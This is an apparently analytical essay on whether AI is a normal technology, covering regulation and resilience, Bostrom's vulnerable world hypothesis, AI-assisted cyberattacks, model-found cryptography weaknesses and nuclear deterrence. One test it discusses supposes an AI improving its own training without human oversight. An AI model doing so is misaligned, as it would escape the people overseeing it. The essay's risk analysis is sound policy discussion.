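In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the American journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but not their argument about safety. He grants that new technologies normally bring economic bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, a dangerous early period before regulation, and arms races between attackers and defenders, such as guns against armour. He notes that more than three years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average and unemployment was under 5%. His objection on safety is that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses."

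He worries that AI models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers did not expect. He concludes that AI is abnormal and that this could justify "extraordinary regulations" to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. oliviahelens divides the question similarly, conceding that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035 but denying that this is the question that matters.

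Thompson did not specify which regulations he had in mind, so Kapoor and Narayanan's reply defined what makes government action extraordinary. They write that it is more extraordinary if it responds to harms that have not yet happened, if it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses the normal democratic process. An emergency order that stopped a company from releasing a model would meet all three criteria.

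Kapoor and Narayanan give two American precedents for being wary of restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower law against knowingly helping a criminal. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the history is mixed, since Americans accepted more surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

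Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For computers, this means paying people to report flaws, installing fixes faster, and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. For biology, it means monitoring the later steps of an attack, such as buying materials and ordering DNA. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI. They don't expect the transition to be painless, and recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites.

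Their own account of government weakens this proposal. They say the federal government has neglected resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, all of which the government is bad at providing. A plan that depends on thousands of hospitals and town councils will probably be late if nobody pays for it, whereas a government can restrict a few AI companies quickly. Resilience also suits harms that people can recover and learn from, and the release of a mirror bacterium would not be one of them.

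The two positions overlap in practice, because Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release, or briefly limiting access to them, can give defenders time to prepare. They object to permanent limits because each new model would need stricter enforcement than the last. Thompson would have to answer that objection. Kapoor and Narayanan's own argument depends on a government being willing to use the extra time.

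### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one mainly by luck, and that they cannot uninvent a technology once they have it.

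In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, physicists of the 1930s discover that anyone can make an atomic bomb from common materials, without uranium-235 or plutonium. Governments ban the materials and suppress the physics, but a few people build bombs anyway, and living in a city becomes too dangerous.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He argues that states cannot currently stop individuals from breaking the law reliably, that no authority can reliably restrain states, and that people's motives vary so much that a few would choose destruction even at great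 cost to themselves. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

His premise about motives has good support. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with trained chemists and plenty of money, released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground and killed 14 people. The group had wanted to kill far more, and its attempts to make biological weapons failed. Some people are therefore willing to kill on a large scale, and lack of skill has been one of the main protections against them.

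It is much less certain whether the urn contains a black ball. Past draws are poor evidence, because a civilisation that had drawn a black ball would not be around to count them. The urn metaphor also treats each invention as separate, although the order in which inventions arrive can matter a great deal. A new virus is less dangerous if people already know how to make a vaccine quickly. Bostrom himself has argued for speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

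Bostrom's remedy for easy nukes is the most disputed part of his argument. He argues that if many individuals could each destroy a city, governments could prevent it only by watching nearly everyone nearly all the time, and he admits that such a system could serve a tyrant. By the formula above, a government would have to stop 99.5% of the 100 dangerous people to cut the yearly risk from 86% to 1%. But this applies to a technology as easy to use as his imaginary bomb. If an attacker still needs something scarce, a government can watch that instead and leave most people alone.

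### What a government can control

The scarce ingredient in an atomic bomb is fissile material. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and concentrating it takes a large factory. Inspectors can weigh the enriched uranium, and a country that uses up its supply has to make more. AI has several partial equivalents, including a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training and which determine what it does.

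| What the builder needs | How easily it spreads | What control can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material, for a bomb | Slowly, because each kilogram needs a large factory | Stops most would-be builders |
| Advanced chips, for AI | Few companies make them, but many rent them out | Limits who can train the largest models |
| Model weights | In minutes or hours, like any other computer file | Little, once somebody has published them |
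| Know-how | Through papers and people who change jobs | Some delay |

Training a leading AI model takes a data centre full of chips that very few factories can make, so Kapoor and Narayanan go too far when they write that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Their claim is much closer to the truth for running a model, because a person who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, needs far fewer chips and can rent them by the hour.

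The important question for misuse is therefore how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best Chinese open model about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and the best American one about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the time between when a laboratory first sees a dangerous ability and when an open model has it is longer than these figures.

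A few extra months can still help defenders. Suppose a laboratory warns them about a flaw, and every two months owners install the fix on half of the systems that are still vulnerable. After three months 35% are still exposed, and after six and a half months about 11%. Controls on closed models can give defenders this time, but they can't protect owners who never install the fix.

### Old methods, faster attacks

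Cyber attackers may be able to exploit AI sooner than defenders. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform attack and defence in cyberspace within months. By late September software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expected one to follow, because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, who cannot yet rely on autonomous systems to protect a network.

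On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said attackers had combined freely available tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But the AI agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run. They were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that later versions might not be. It thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

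AI can make existing kinds of attack more harmful by making them cheaper. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to carry out and succeeds 5% of the time. It makes money on average only if success brings in more than $200,000, which protects a small dental practice. If AI cuts the cost to $100 and the success rate stays the same, attackers can profit from any victim able to pay more than $2,000, including people whose main protection was that they weren't worth the trouble.

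A week later the NCSC published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a test with no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The November post described what attackers were doing and the December post described what the best models could do, so the two are consistent. If open models stay six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity, attackers could have similar abilities by the middle of 2027.

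The rise in attacks fits Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that attackers can skip organisational change. The NCSC's advice also supports their view that known defences still work. But in *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, so many of them had not paid for those defences even before AI made attacks easier.

### A weakness in the mathematics

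A flaw in the mathematics of encryption can affect everyone who relies on the same method, whereas most software flaws affect one company's customers, and the company can send them a fix. Much encryption depends on problems that are easy to create but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to solve. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two very large prime numbers but might need longer than the age of the universe to recover them from the product. If someone finds a much faster way to solve such a problem, every system that depends on it becomes weaker on the same day.

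On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies had told the American government, and they said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name any affected method, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they won't publish how they found the weaknesses.

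American officials had sounded less united three days earlier. Three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA's own notice described "a significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive data. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) adds that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both may be right, since a weakness that only a few people know how to use can grow from a small danger into a large one as others find it.

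A replacement was ready because cryptographers had spent years preparing for a different danger, quantum computers. In 2024 the American standards agency NIST published its first methods designed to withstand them, and the companies say that the new weaknesses do not affect these methods. Without them, the laboratories would have had a dangerous secret and no replacement to offer the people at risk. Having one ready is the kind of resilience Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

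The weaknesses still have to stay secret until everyone has switched to new encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and organisations with older equipment will probably take longer. Two laboratories found weaknesses within a few months, so a third may too. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer whom the companies cite, argued against slowing the research because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. New encryption also can't protect messages that a spy has already recorded and may one day be able to read.

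### Could AI upset nuclear deterrence?

Bostrom's hypothesis also covers technologies that tempt governments to attack. In a version he calls "safe first strike", a country that attacks first can destroy its enemy's weapons and escape retaliation. Some theorists think AI could make this possible by finding all of an enemy's missiles and submarines at once, disabling the networks leaders use to give orders, or making missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived. The first country with this ability could threaten even nuclear-armed rivals, much as the United States could in principle threaten its rivals between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. This change in power would not depend on how many firms used AI.

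Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think this is unlikely (interview with 80,000 Hours, 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*). Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, the oceans are huge and noisy, and the submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help more with finding missile launchers on lorries, because it is good at picking out vehicles in satellite images. But the defender can respond with nets, tunnels, dummy launchers and faster lorries, none of which requires advanced technology. Decoys also cost less than missile-defence interceptors.

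An attacker would need near-perfect success. If it has a 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of finding all ten. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Destroying 95% of the warheads in a country's military stockpile would, on 2025 estimates, leave Russia with about 215 and China with about 30.

But the chances may not be independent. A new kind of sensor, or a way into the defender's own communications, could reveal every submarine at once. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a cyberattack on command networks is the most plausible route, since it might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy the remaining launchers. But they argue that no country can test such an attack on the real target without risking war. Some states have also arranged for retaliation without orders from the top. British submarine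 commanders carry sealed letters from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Dead Hand.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue persuasively that no sensible leader would launch hundreds of warheads in reliance on an untested system. But a leader who expects to be attacked anyway may accept worse odds in order to strike first. Fear could also do damage without any new capability. A government that suspects its missiles are vulnerable may keep them ready to launch within minutes, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. Winter-Levy and Lalwani share this worry. They add that if AI improves faster than states can adapt, one side may be exposed for a time without knowing it, because a rival can get better at analyzing satellite images without any visible sign.

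Their argument also holds only for countries with nuclear weapons or an ally who would use them. They point out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia can resist American pressure because it could retaliate. Most countries could not threaten a power with a large lead in military AI in this way. The United States did not win in Vietnam or Afghanistan despite its technical superiority, so such a lead would not guarantee control. But those wars were still disasters for the people who lived there.

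### Makrehchi's five tests

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), Masoud Makrehchi, a computer engineer at Ontario Tech University, tries to combine the ordinary and the catastrophic views of AI. He expects most uses of AI to resemble earlier computing, which societies governed with standards, audits and liability. He compares the extreme risks to those of nuclear weapons, but notes that AI costs less to spread. He therefore calls AI "governable in its median effects, but potentially singular in its tail risks", and proposes five tests for whether it is leaving its normal course.

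| Test | Sign of a sharp break | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Simple trends stop predicting performance in many fields | Several measures follow steady trends, though most forecasters guessed too low |
| Self-improvement | AI materially improves its own training or use without human oversight | AI speeds up research, but people still direct it |
| Governance | Harm grows faster than oversight | AI-assisted attacks have risen, though known precautions would stop most |
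| Resources | Computing power, energy and data no longer limit progress | Computing power still limits it |
| Absorption | Change overwhelms jobs, schools and law within months | Hiring of programmers has slowed, without a general breakdown |

On this evidence, AI is still mostly on its normal course, and the result most likely to change is the one for self-improvement. But the same tests would have supported a similar conclusion about the atomic bomb at the start of July 1945, a month before Hiroshima. Physicists could calculate the energy of fission in advance, the bomb could not improve itself, and fissile material was scarce. Courts and labour markets were working as usual, and there was no harm for an overseer to measure.

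The tests fail on the atomic bomb because they mostly measure a technology's typical effects, while Makrehchi worries most about extreme ones. The governance and absorption tests reveal harm only after people have suffered it. The resource test concerns those who build models, but an attacker can download one. Even the forecasting test can miss a danger, since a model whose scores rise smoothly may become just good enough to find a previously unknown weakness.

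Makrehchi is also too reassured by history. He lists seven great changes, from writing to the internet, and concludes that societies eventually governed all of them. One is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, which he says states and markets absorbed. Those states and markets were European. By most estimates, disease, war and forced labour killed the majority of the people in the Americas, and the Aztec and Inca states collapsed.

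A better test for extreme harm would compare how quickly a dangerous ability spreads with how quickly the people exposed to it can protect themselves. In October 2026, open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, and a hospital may well need longer than that to replace old equipment.
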